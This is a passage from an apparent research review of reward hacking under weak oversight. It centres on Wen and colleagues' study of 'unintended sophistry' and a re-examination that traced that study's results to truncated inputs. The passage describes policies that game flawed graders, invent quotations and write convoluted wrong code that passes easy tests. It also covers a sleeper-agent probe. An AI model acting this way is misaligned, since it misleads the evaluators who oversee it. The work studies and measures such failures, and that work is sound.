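*Checking the Checkers* describes similar experiments by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks. A policy trained with an accurate grader answered 85.6% of questions correctly. Accuracy was 0.6% when the grader also rewarded answers containing a trigger, the word "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was opening with "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a drop, because using it added too little reward. The loss in accuracy depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the policy used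 it before training.

Similar failures occur with graders that nobody has sabotaged. The synthesis describes a language model grader that scored answers too highly when they contained phrases that introduce a line of reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Another grader sometimes accepted empty answers. Five of the ten training runs against it on a set of maths problems collapsed, mostly into producing empty outputs.

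Incomplete unit tests can be less dangerous than these examples suggest. When researchers trained a policy on basic Python problems with tests that let some wrong programs through, the flawed tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy was not learning to exploit the gaps in the tests. An experimenter who simulates weak raters with an incomplete check may find no harm for the same reason. *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring a grader's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

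Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared wrong labels that a policy could act on with wrong labels that it could not. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems and replaced some of the correct answers in the answer key with either wrong answers the policy had just given or strings it would almost never write. The table shows the average score on six maths benchmarks. The untrained model scored 24.8.

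| Wrong labels | Policy almost never writes them | Policy's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% of the labels wrong, the policy still improved a great deal if it could not produce the wrong answers, but it ended up worse than the untrained model if it could. If a problem's answer key contains an answer the policy never writes, every attempt gets a reward of 0, so the grader's J for that problem is 0 and the policy learns nothing from it. If the key contains one of the policy's own mistakes, the grader rewards that mistake and gives right answers nothing, so J is negative.

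The gap is small between 30% and 70%, and it doesn't grow steadily with the share of wrong labels, so some of these differences may be noise. On three tests outside mathematics, though, the gap at 50% was 8 points. *Checking the Checkers* also reports a milder result from other experiments with labels based on a model's own errors, where making all the labels wrong lowered scores by 9.8 points on average. Yang and colleagues kept replacing the labels with the policy's latest mistakes, which may explain why their policy did worse.

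People who judge answers are closer to the harmful case. They see only what the policy writes, so every wrong answer they approve is one the policy can produce again.

### Why random rewards sometimes work

Random rewards produced the 21.4-point gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score, even though they have a J of 0 and, by this theory, the model should have learned nothing from them. They did little for other model families. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

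One explanation is that the training algorithm strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. GRPO limits how far a single update can move a token's probability, usually to between 80% and 120% of its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, those limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the upper limit never applies. The algorithm therefore cuts off large decreases but not increases, so random updates raise the probability on average. For a token with a probability of 0.5, both limits apply and the updates roughly cancel out. Qwen's maths models often reason by writing code, and strengthening that habit might raise their scores.

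Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model mostly recovers memorised answers. When shown only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen's score fell to 2.0% on LiveMathBench questions released after the model.

They also found that much of the apparent gain came from a low starting score. Putting questions in Qwen's official chat format made the untrained model do much worse. Training largely brought it back to the level it could reach without the format.

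Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, so that the model could not rely on memorised answers. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model's performance. This is strong evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memorisation explains the whole MATH-500 result, because the new problems also required a different skill and used a reward that gave partial credit for close answers.

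Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the limits on each update create too small a bias to teach the model anything useful. They argue that the limits make the model's outputs more predictable, which does not by itself make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which would be hard to explain by Qwen's memorization of the test. But their experiments focus on MATH-500, so they don't settle whether the gains would carry over to new questions. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the original gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

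### Choosing models and test questions

An experimenter can guard against mistaking a useless grader for a good one without deciding who is right. Using the same starting model in both runs is not enough, because the model can draw on the same memorised answers in each.

The test questions should therefore be newer than the policy's training data, or generated for the experiment. QuALITY and APPS have been public since 2021, so a recent model may have seen their questions and answers. Wu and colleagues found signs of memorised maths questions in the Qwen3 models too. An experimenter can repeat their check by asking the policy to complete partial questions.

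The experiment also needs policies from several model families. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, but other models can respond quite differently to the same errors. With the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

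## The study that found more approval of wrong answers in reading and coding

The experiments with synthetic labels mostly measured whether a policy became less accurate, not whether people would believe its mistakes. The best-known evidence on that question comes from the reading and coding study that Wen and colleagues released in September 2024 and published at ICLR in 2025. After RLHF, the study's evaluators approved wrong answers 18 to 24 percentage points more often, although the policies were hardly more accurate.

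Wen and colleagues call this effect "unintended sophistry". Sophistry is persuasive argument for a false conclusion, and "unintended" means that the developers did not set out to produce it. The term does not imply that a model means to deceive anyone. Experimenters produce intended sophistry by instructing a model to deceive people, training it on examples of bad behaviour or giving it a reward designed to be easy to exploit. The study tested whether ordinary RLHF has a similar effect without any of these.

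The policy never receives the evaluators' verdicts during training. It learns only what raises its training reward, so it will mislead evaluators only if the wrong answers that the reward model scores highly also convince people. Wen and colleagues expected some overlap because a reward model is trained on human judgments and may reproduce human weaknesses.

### The policies and the three training rewards

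Wen and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for coding. They first trained the reading model to imitate 531 answers with supporting arguments, and the coding model to imitate 2,148 correct programs from APPS. They then trained both models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using 8,525 items for reading and 2,165 problems for coding.

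The researchers trained the reading policy twice from the same starting point, each time with a different reward model. One of these, the task-specific reward model, predicts whether a person would accept an answer and its argument. Its 8,525 labels came from an earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which people judged arguments that other people or GPT-4 had written. Khan and colleagues set no time limit and asked the judges to do their best.

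The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one. Developers widely use these comparisons to rank chatbots. Wen and colleagues point out that the people who give such crowdsourced feedback are often anonymous and untrained, and may spend only a minute on each comparison. Users also choose their own prompts, so probably few comparisons involve questions about a long story.

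For coding, no set of human judgments was large enough to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues ran a pilot to see how their programmers checked a program. The programmers relied heavily on simple unit tests they wrote themselves, averaging 2.4 per program, and avoided difficult inputs such as very large numbers. To imitate this, the researchers set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. A test counted as easier if more of the starting policy's programs passed it.

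This reward correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts. Two evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other, so the two tests predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person did. The full set of tests, which determines whether a program is correct, correlated at only 0.49 with the verdicts.

The two easy tests therefore approximate the evaluators' judgments fairly well, but a correlation does not show that the tests and the evaluators are wrong about the same programs. The reward does not include any judgment of the code itself, so a policy does not directly increase it by writing code that looks right or is hard to follow.

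### How the evaluators worked

Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. After a trial of ten arguments each, the researchers kept 35. They removed people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For coding, they kept 10 of 20 recruits after a trial, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. They removed people who appeared to be submitting ChatGPT's answers or who tested programs carelessly.

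The screening probably lowered the false positive rates both before and after RLHF, because it removed some of the people who were easiest to mislead. A developer who hires raters without a trial might see higher rates.

Readers had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on inputs of their choice, but the interface prevented them from copying the code into a chatbot. Wen and colleagues assigned questions at random and did not tell evaluators which policy had produced an output. No evaluator saw the same question twice, because someone who had already worked out the answer would find a second output easier to judge.

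Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 otherwise. Programmers' pay depended on their stated confidence as well:

| Programmer's judgment | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A programmer with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as real probabilities. The payment scheme doesn't favour approval over rejection, but an "unsure" verdict counts as a rejection, so pushing doubtful programmers to take a side probably raised the false positive rate for both policies.

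Wen and colleagues reweighted the verdicts because exactly one of the two policies was right on only 50 of the 250 questions in each comparison. If this happens on 40% of the whole dataset, for example, those 50 questions must carry 40% of the weight, and each counts about 2.7 times as much as one of the other 200. The reweighted approval and error rates are therefore somewhat less precise than rates from an ordinary sample of 250.

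### More approval without more accuracy

The table shows how the evaluators' verdicts changed after RLHF. Changes are in percentage points, and the false positive rates cover only questions that both policies got wrong.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
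| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reading reward, it fell by 1.8 points.

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 and 23.5 points in the two reading comparisons and by 18.3 points in coding. With about 100 shared errors per comparison, each result has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the true rise in coding could plausibly be from 5 to 32 points. Both reading runs began with the same policy, but its measured false positive rate was 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other because the comparisons used different questions. The 0.6-point difference between the reading results is therefore far too small to show that one reward was more harmful than the other.

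The results also help to rule out the possibility that evaluators simply became more lenient. Subtracting the formula for evaluation error from the formula for approval gives

approval − evaluation error = 2 × (share of outputs that are right and approved) − correctness

Assuming correctness stayed level in the coding run and the reading run with the task-specific reward, the share of outputs that were right and approved fell by about 5 points in the task-specific reading run and hardly changed in the other two runs. The share that were wrong and approved rose by about 11 points in the task-specific reading run, 9 in the reading run with the general reward and 14 in coding. If evaluators had simply become more lenient, they would have approved more right outputs as well.

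After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, readers misjudged 58.5% of its answers, compared with about 50% expected from tossing a coin. If half of the answers were right, and the 65.1% false positive rate applied to all the wrong ones, readers approved only about 48% of the right answers, so their approval had become weak evidence that an answer was wrong. The choice of options may have contributed, since the wrong option was always the one that readers without a time limit had found most tempting. A polished argument may be especially effective for an option that already looks plausible.

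After RLHF, readers were also more often 100% confident that a wrong answer was correct. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in confidence ratings of 75%, even though the pay scheme rewarded claims of certainty. Wen and colleagues suggest that programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### Checks on the evaluators

A few gullible evaluators could have produced these results, so Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the policy before and after RLHF. The rate was higher after RLHF for 71% of readers in the run with the task-specific reward, 76% of readers in the run with the general reward, and 90% of programmers. They also used a paired t-test, with each person as one observation, to check whether the average increase was larger than chance would explain. The p-values were 0.003 for each reading run and 0.049 for coding,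 just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The coding test had little statistical power because it included only ten people. Both the test and the individual comparisons use the overall evaluation error rate, which includes rejections of correct outputs, so they do not directly confirm the rise in false positives. They also do not show how much the results depend on the training run. Other evaluators would probably have made more mistakes on these particular policies too, but a second PPO run with the same reward might have produced a more or less misleading policy.

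Lower effort is unlikely to explain the programmers' extra mistakes. On average, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the starting policy's) and wrote slightly more tests for them, with more varied inputs.

The same check is less informative for reading, because readers used the full three minutes with both policies. They may have needed more time for the trained policy's answers but had none left. If training made the arguments longer, readers would have had less time for the passage, and the longer arguments would have caused some of the extra mistakes.

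### A wrong answer with better evidence

One reading question asks about redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The correct answer is that redirecting funds could improve the publications overall. Both policies chose the other option, that it would give publishers more funds.

The starting policy argued in its own words that publishers would have more money to invest and would collect more publication fees. The trained policy began with two long quotations. The first gives a study's estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy and $16 billion to the US economy, and the second gives an estimate of $25.8 million a year for Australia. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

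Wen and colleagues present this as a case of fabricated evidence, but that seems only partly right. The first quotation matches the original text almost word for word, including the figures. The second appears to be invented. The original does mention a study of Australia, but that study found the benefits of open access were 51 times greater than the costs.

The genuine quotation may have been the more misleading of the two. A reader who checked would have found it in the passage and might then have trusted the rest of the argument. But it is about gains to whole economies, so it doesn't support the claim that publishers would have more money. The discussion of redirecting funds comes much later. A reader can confirm in a few seconds that a quotation is real, but has to understand the passage to judge whether it supports the answer.

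The starting policy also invented evidence, but evaluators often found this evidence irrelevant or nonsensical. It sometimes contradicted itself too. In one answer, it argued at length for the right option before endorsing the wrong one, and the evaluator noticed. The trained policy more often supported a single option throughout.

A question about "hybrid" journals shows a subtler fault. The right answer was that these journals make some articles free and charge readers for others, but both policies chose an option that linked them with "green" open access. The starting policy's argument was that hybrid journals mix green and gold open access, and an evaluator pointed out that this could not be what set them apart. The trained policy's argument was that hybrid journals let authors pay for free access and so must be using green practices. An evaluator found this reasonable, but green open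 access means putting a copy in a repository, which does not involve paying the journal. The trained policy gave no quotation here, so the evaluator had less to check.

These examples show how a wrong answer can become more convincing, but Wen and colleagues selected them, so we cannot infer from them how common each fault was.

### A wrong program that passed the evaluator's tests

In one coding problem, a list contains only the numbers 1 and −1. The program receives a series of queries, each for a stretch of the list, such as positions 2 to 5. It must print 1 if some rearrangement of the whole list would make that stretch add up to zero, and 0 otherwise. Such a rearrangement exists exactly when the stretch has an even length and the list contains enough of each number to fill half the stretch.

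The starting policy's program sorts the list and uses a short function called "check", which looks only at the first and last numbers in the stretch. If they cancel out, the program prints 1. This is wrong for a three-number stretch that begins with −1 and ends with 1, because three numbers that are each −1 or 1 can't add up to zero. The short, separate function made the mistake easy for the evaluator to find.

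The trained policy's program defines no functions. It sorts the queries, keeps a running total and processes the queries in a nested loop. It also updates a counter that never affects the output. The evaluator could not easily follow the code and wrote tests instead, and the program passed them all.

The program has two serious faults. It prints 0 for every query whose stretch includes the last number in the list, so it fails on the list 1, −1 when the query covers both numbers. It also prints its answers in the order it sorted the queries, which may not be the original order. But 0 is often the right answer for simple inputs, such as a single number or a list of identical numbers, so a few easy tests can miss both faults. The program passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting policy's program.

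Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. Training rewarded programs for handling easy inputs, and the evaluators mostly tested easy inputs, so a simpler possible explanation is that the policy passed their tests without learning anything about people. This would still be harmful, and it would probably happen with any incomplete check that resembles the one people use.

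Part of the increase in false positives may also reflect real progress. The table compares four pairs of wrong programs that Wen and colleagues describe in detail.

| Problem | Tests passed by the starting policy's program | Tests passed by the trained policy's program |
|---|---|---|
| Counting words in a text | 0.0% | 26.8% |
| Using winter tyres | 34.2% | 44.7% |
| Rearranging 1s and −1s | 58.3% | 26.8% |
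| Drawing parallel lines | 58.1% | 32.6% |

In the first pair, the starting policy's program failed every test, apparently because it read the wrong line of the input. The trained policy's program was still wrong, but it had fixed that error, which almost any test would have exposed. In the last two pairs, evaluators approved the program that was further from correct, so partial progress cannot explain their approval. Four chosen examples are not enough to establish which pattern was more common.

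Two other changes in the code were consistent with what the evaluators reported. The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and a higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first. For instance, in a problem about giving change to people in a queue, the starting policy's program checked the two previous people even when there were none. Wen and colleagues expected this to crash the program, but Python would instead read values from the end of the list. An experienced programmer could still spot the fault without running the code.

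The reward did not directly favour complicated code, so it is unclear why the code became harder to read. Short functions may have been less common in programs that passed the two easy tests.

### An attempt to detect the wrong programs automatically

Wen and colleagues also tried to identify wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They trained a probe, a small classifier, on the model's activations as it processed "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether it was a helpful AI. MacDiarmid and colleagues had used a similar probe on a "sleeper agent", a model that Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt.

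The original probe had an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen flawed program higher than a sound one, and guessing gives 50%. On the policy trained with RLHF, the new probe did little or no better than guessing.

Wen and colleagues conclude that a method that detects intended sophistry may not detect the unintended kind. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had learned two ways of behaving, with and without the trigger, which a probe can learn to tell apart. The RLHF policy may have attempted every problem in much the same way, and its activations may not have clearly shown which attempts had failed. The probe's poor result is therefore not evidence that the policy represented its programs as wrong and hid the fact.

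### Training on the correct answers

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report training policies on the oracle reward, which comes directly from the gold labels. The reading policy earned a reward only for choosing the right option, and the coding policy only for passing all of a problem's tests. Evaluators then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions, chosen at random.

Correctness rose on both tasks, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. Wen and colleagues conclude that the flaws in those rewards had led the policies to exploit human weaknesses. They also take the gain in correctness as a sign that their implementation of RLHF worked. The gain shows that the training procedure could make the policies more accurate when the reward reflected actual correctness. But training on the oracle reward bypasses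 the reward models, so the result can't rule out a fault in how those models were built.

This arm comes closer to isolating the training signal than the main comparison of each policy before and after RLHF, because flaws in the reward cannot explain an increase in false positives that also occurs with the oracle reward. The small increase with the oracle reward suggests that most of the 18 to 24 points came from the imperfect rewards. But this estimate is less precise than the main result. The starting policy probably got about 80 of the 160 questions wrong, and oracle training would have corrected some of those errors. If both policies got the same 60 questions wrong and false positive rates were near 40%, the margin of error on the change would be about 18 points either way.

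The reading result is also hard to interpret. The oracle reward did not depend on the arguments, so training improved the policy's choice of option but did not encourage better explanations. Readers generally found the explanations unconvincing and often answered "unsure", which counts as a rejection. The false positive rate may have stayed low partly because the policy's arguments were weak for both right and wrong answers.

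Competent human raters would probably reward a clear, well-supported argument as well as the right option. A policy trained on their judgments might learn to argue better, even for wrong answers. Its false positive rate could then be higher than the oracle-trained policy's, even if the raters made few mistakes. So the difference between the oracle arm and the main reading runs probably overstates the effect of weak oversight.

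The coding comparison avoids this problem because both rewards depended only on whether a program passed its tests. Programmers who judged the oracle-trained policy became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct. This comparison is the closest the study comes to a within-task experiment with synthetic weak labels.

One remaining difference is that the policy received fewer rewards under the stricter standard, because a program is much less likely to pass all its tests than the easiest two. The policy trained under that standard may therefore have changed less and had less opportunity to become misleading. An experimenter could check this by comparing policies that have moved equally far from the starting policy or made equal progress on their own training rewards.

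### What the study kept the same

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study evaluators of different ability. All the readers were experienced with this kind of task, all the programmers knew Python well, and each group had a single time limit. They recommend repeating the evaluation with more and less capable people. They also suggest testing whether feedback more detailed than a verdict of right or wrong would be harder to exploit.

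Changing the evaluators would show who is most easily misled by the finished policies, but not whether better raters would have trained less misleading policies, because the evaluators' verdicts and time limits did not influence training.

The two reading runs also cannot serve as a comparison of strong and weak raters. The false positive rate rose by almost the same amount with both rewards, even though the task-specific labels came from people who were judging answers to reading questions and had no time limit. But the reward models also differed in the number and kind of labels, which could have hidden a benefit from more careful raters. Neither reward model received the passage that the questions were about, and this omission could have influenced the results more than the raters did. Chandna and colleagues treat it as a bug in the training setup.

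## What a re-examination of that study found

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to extend the study by using AI feedback in place of human feedback. When they reran its reading experiment from the published code, each trained policy gave the same letter, "A" or "B", about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues supplied with the code already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which they had not known.

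A policy with this habit is right about half the time if the right answers are evenly divided between the two letters, so its accuracy alone would not reveal the habit. But it is clearly not using the story to choose. Chandna and colleagues read the code to find out why and discovered that most of the story was missing.

### What the policy and the graders received

During reinforcement learning, the code cut off each story after 482 tokens, so the policy received roughly the first tenth of a typical QuALITY passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens at once, but that is 8.5 times the limit in the code.

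Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate how many questions this left unanswerable. They gave it each question with both the full story and the shortened one. It first answered from the full story, and was right on 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions. They then had it assess whether the shortened story contained enough information to settle the answer unambiguously. It rated the shortened story insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

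That standard is strict because the opening of a story can make one option more likely without showing which is correct. Even so, the policy had little room to improve. If it can determine the answer to 12% of the questions and guesses on the other 88%, it gets 56% right.

The task-specific reward model was trained on the question, the two options, and an answer with its argument, but not the story, and it scored the policy's outputs from the same information. The general reward model also scored reading answers without the story. Neither could check quotations against the story, so an invented quotation could score as high as a real one.

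The study's first author explained that the people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had not been given the whole story either. But those people, who took part in Khan and colleagues' experiment, had a tool that confirmed which quotations really came from the story, and in some versions of the experiment they read arguments from both sides. The reward model had to imitate their verdicts without that help.

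The code also limited the coding policy by cutting each problem description to 384 tokens and stopping each program at 384 tokens. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues say about 35% of descriptions were too long, but in their detailed account they say roughly 30%. Contest problems often describe the input format near the end, so a shortened description may omit the format the program has to read.

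### The new training runs

Chandna and colleagues ran new experiments in one setting, the reading task with the general reward model. They first reproduced the original pattern, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell.

They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could take in more text, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B. They also rewrote the prompts. The policy now had to reason before answering instead of giving the answer first. The reward model now had to judge whether the answer was right, and its prompt distinguished quotations that matched the story word for word from those that did not.

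In a final run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's story and withheld the reward model's story again.

| Run | Model and prompts | Policy's story | Reward model's story | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | Llama 2, original prompts | First 482 tokens | None | About 52% → 50% |
| Reproduction | Llama 2, original prompts | First 482 tokens | None | Fell slightly |
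| Corrected | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Full | Full | 49% → 72% |
| Cuts restored | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Shortened | None | Stayed near chance |

In their note on the training curves, Chandna and colleagues give a second pair of figures for the corrected run, with accuracy rising from 36% to 70%. They do not explain why the two pairs differ, but the 36% probably counts responses that ended without an answer as wrong. The policy had to reason first, so it sometimes reached its length limit before answering, especially early in training. If half the answers it gave were right, a score of 36% would mean that 28% of its responses contained no answer.

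The rise from 36% therefore probably comes partly from learning to finish answers and partly from learning to answer correctly. Finishing alone can't explain the final 70% or 72%, because a policy that finished every answer and guessed would score about 50%. The corrected policy also stopped favouring one letter and split its answers fairly evenly between "A" and "B".

### What restoring the cuts showed

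With the stories cut again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement in the corrected run depended on the full stories. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, so by their definition it had disappeared even without the full stories.

They nevertheless write that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original setup. Their final run contradicts this, because the text was missing there too and accuracy did not fall. The difference must have come from the new model, the new prompts or both, or from chance if results vary much between runs. They did not test the model and the prompts separately. Each full-story run took eight A100 GPUs about three days, and they had a tight academic budget.

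The quotation check is one possible reason. If the check stayed on when the story was withheld, the reward model could still distinguish real quotations from invented ones. That would have made it a better grader than the original, which had no such check.

The conclusion also depends on how reward hacking is defined. In the original study, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points with the general reward. The worrying result was that people approved more wrong answers, which can happen even when a policy's accuracy stays level. In Chandna and colleagues' final run, the policy gained reward without choosing the right option more often, so it must have improved in some other way. It may have learned to finish its answers, or to argue more persuasively for whatever it had chosen. Only human evaluators could establish whether its wrong answers had become more convincing, and the re-examination did not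 use any.

In *Position*, which Fluri helped to supervise, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) criticise research on misaligned models for often reporting a single setup without testing how much each design choice matters. In one example, changing how the same outputs were scored moved the measured rate of misalignment from 3.7% to 12.9%. Their criticism applies to the original reading experiment and, to some extent, to the re-examination, which changed the model and prompts together.

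### Whether the limits were part of the design

Chandna and colleagues shared their findings with the original team, who replied that flawed reward models were intrinsic to the design. The team described the study as a "model organism", a model built to have a problem so that researchers can study it. They said they wanted to simulate flawed supervision, but had not prompted the policy to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, a reward that a policy can exploit does not by itself make the resulting behaviour intentional.

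They also defended the setup as realistic. Raters with limited time cannot check a long article, so a reward model that doesn't see the article simulates their situation. Cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, including the library they used. They agreed that leading AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid this, but thought many others might not.

The argument about raters has some merit, because a developer may well have to rely on people who haven't read the source. But a grader with no story is weaker than a hurried rater who can search one. People whom Pang and colleagues gave 45 seconds with a story answered 48.2% of ordinary four-option questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The evaluators in the reading study also had the passage during their three minutes, so a reward model that imitated them would have had some information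 about which answers were right.

The argument about cutting inputs is weaker. It is evidence that other developers may make the same mistake, but not that the result applies to developers who give the policy the input it needs. Llama 3.1, which accepts about 128,000 tokens, had also come out a couple of months before the study.

Chandna and colleagues object that Wen and colleagues' paper mentions neither the missing text nor the cuts. This is not quite right about the graders, because an appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's input as the question, the answer options, and the answer with its argument. The table omits the passage, which was also missing from the actual input.

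But the same table lists only the question and answer options as the policy's input during reinforcement learning, although the code also gave the policy the start of the story. A reader could reasonably assume that the table left out the passage for brevity in both cases. The table gives no length limits, and the main text describes the training as a standard RLHF pipeline. The paper therefore contains a clue about the graders but does not disclose that the policy could not answer most of the questions.

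### An uninformed grader and an uninformed policy

Withholding the story from the grader is a form of weak oversight because the grader has to judge an answer by its plausibility and its argument. An experimenter can then study what the policy learns from those judgments.

Withholding the story from the policy is a separate handicap. Accuracy would stay near 56% even if the grader had the answer key, because the policy has little evidence for choosing a better answer. That ceiling is approximate, since Wen and colleagues' reading policy did become more accurate when they trained it on the oracle reward. If the policy had the same shortened stories, it must have used partial evidence in the opening or clues in the wording of the options.

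Showing the policy only the opening of the story also changes what it can learn from a weak grader. A policy with the full story can earn more reward by finding the right answer and the evidence for it, or by arguing better for a wrong one. With only the opening, the policy usually has to guess, so its main way to earn more is to argue better. It also had to pick one of the two options, so it could not learn to answer "I don't know."

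The corrected run removed both handicaps and the final run restored both, so their separate effects are unknown. The shortened stories were probably enough by themselves to keep accuracy near chance. It is unclear whether a policy with the full story would also have failed to improve if the grader alone had lacked it.

The missing run would therefore give the policy the full story and the grader none of it, while keeping the model and prompts from the corrected run. Its result would depend on whether the grader can see that right answers come with better arguments. The policy can often defend the right option by quoting a passage that plainly supports it, but to defend a wrong option it may have to exaggerate what a passage shows or invent one. If the grader can tell the difference without the story, it will reward right answers more often than wrong ones, and accuracy should rise. If invented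 evidence looks just as good, training will do little to make the policy choose correctly.

Human evaluators would still have to judge the outputs, because accuracy could rise while the remaining errors became more convincing.

### The closest existing evidence

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports an experiment close to the missing run. The policy, based on Llama 3 8B, read whole QuALITY stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, saw only the quotations the policy selected. In the "consultancy" condition, the policy argued for an assigned option, which was correct half the time. Training the policy to persuade the judge did not make the judge more accurate. When the policy instead learned by debating a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

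The consultancy result suggests that giving the policy the story does not by itself make its arguments more informative to a judge who doesn't have the story. But the policy could not choose its side, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have chosen the right answer more often. A policy that nearly always answers "B" is similar, because it argues for the right option about half the time regardless of the story.

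There is more direct evidence from mathematics that an informed policy can learn to exploit a weak grader. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style problems. The policy had everything it needed to solve them. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, graded each solution by reading it and judging whether the final answer was right.

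Accuracy on new problems rose at first to about 73%, compared with 77% for a policy trained on the known answers. It then fell while the reward kept rising, because the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the grader accepted. The policy exploited an even weaker grader faster. Reward hacking therefore doesn't require withholding information from the policy. However, this grader lacked ability rather than access to a text, and no people judged the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy's errors would have misled human raters.

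The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about the corrected reading run, which lasted 536 training steps, because accuracy can improve under an imperfect grader for a while before it declines. The corrected reward model had access to the full story and may have been much harder to exploit, but a longer run would be a better test.

### What remains of the reading result

The re-examination doesn't change the human evaluators' results. They had the passage and three minutes, and they approved about 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers after the model's training. The study is still evidence that arguments optimised for a grader without the passage can mislead people who have it but are short of time.

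The study is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that predates the re-examination, interprets the 9.4-point rise in approval and the 1.8-point fall in correctness as a policy learning to exploit human biases. The shortened stories are a simpler explanation for why correctness did not improve. They probably also increased the effect on people, since the policy had so little opportunity to earn reward by being right.

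Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the reading experiment that used the task-specific reward model. That experiment had the same problems, so its similar rise in false positives does little to support the original interpretation. Both reading runs might still be relevant to a chatbot that has to answer without the documents it needs. Such a chatbot may learn to bluff if its graders cannot check its answers and never reward it for admitting ignorance.

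The corrected run makes it less likely that RLHF would leave accuracy flat on this task, but it provides no false positive rate. If evaluators approved 45% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, with accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the share of all outputs that were both wrong and approved would fall from 23% to 18%. Evaluators would be misled less often overall, even though each remaining error would be harder to catch.

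Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval can encourage a model to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from hired annotators. But they object that this study provides little information about how often it happens in standard RLHF or how large the effect is.

A literature search found no replication of the original human evaluation and no study that tested the missing combination of a fully informed policy and a grader without the story.

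### What remains of the coding result

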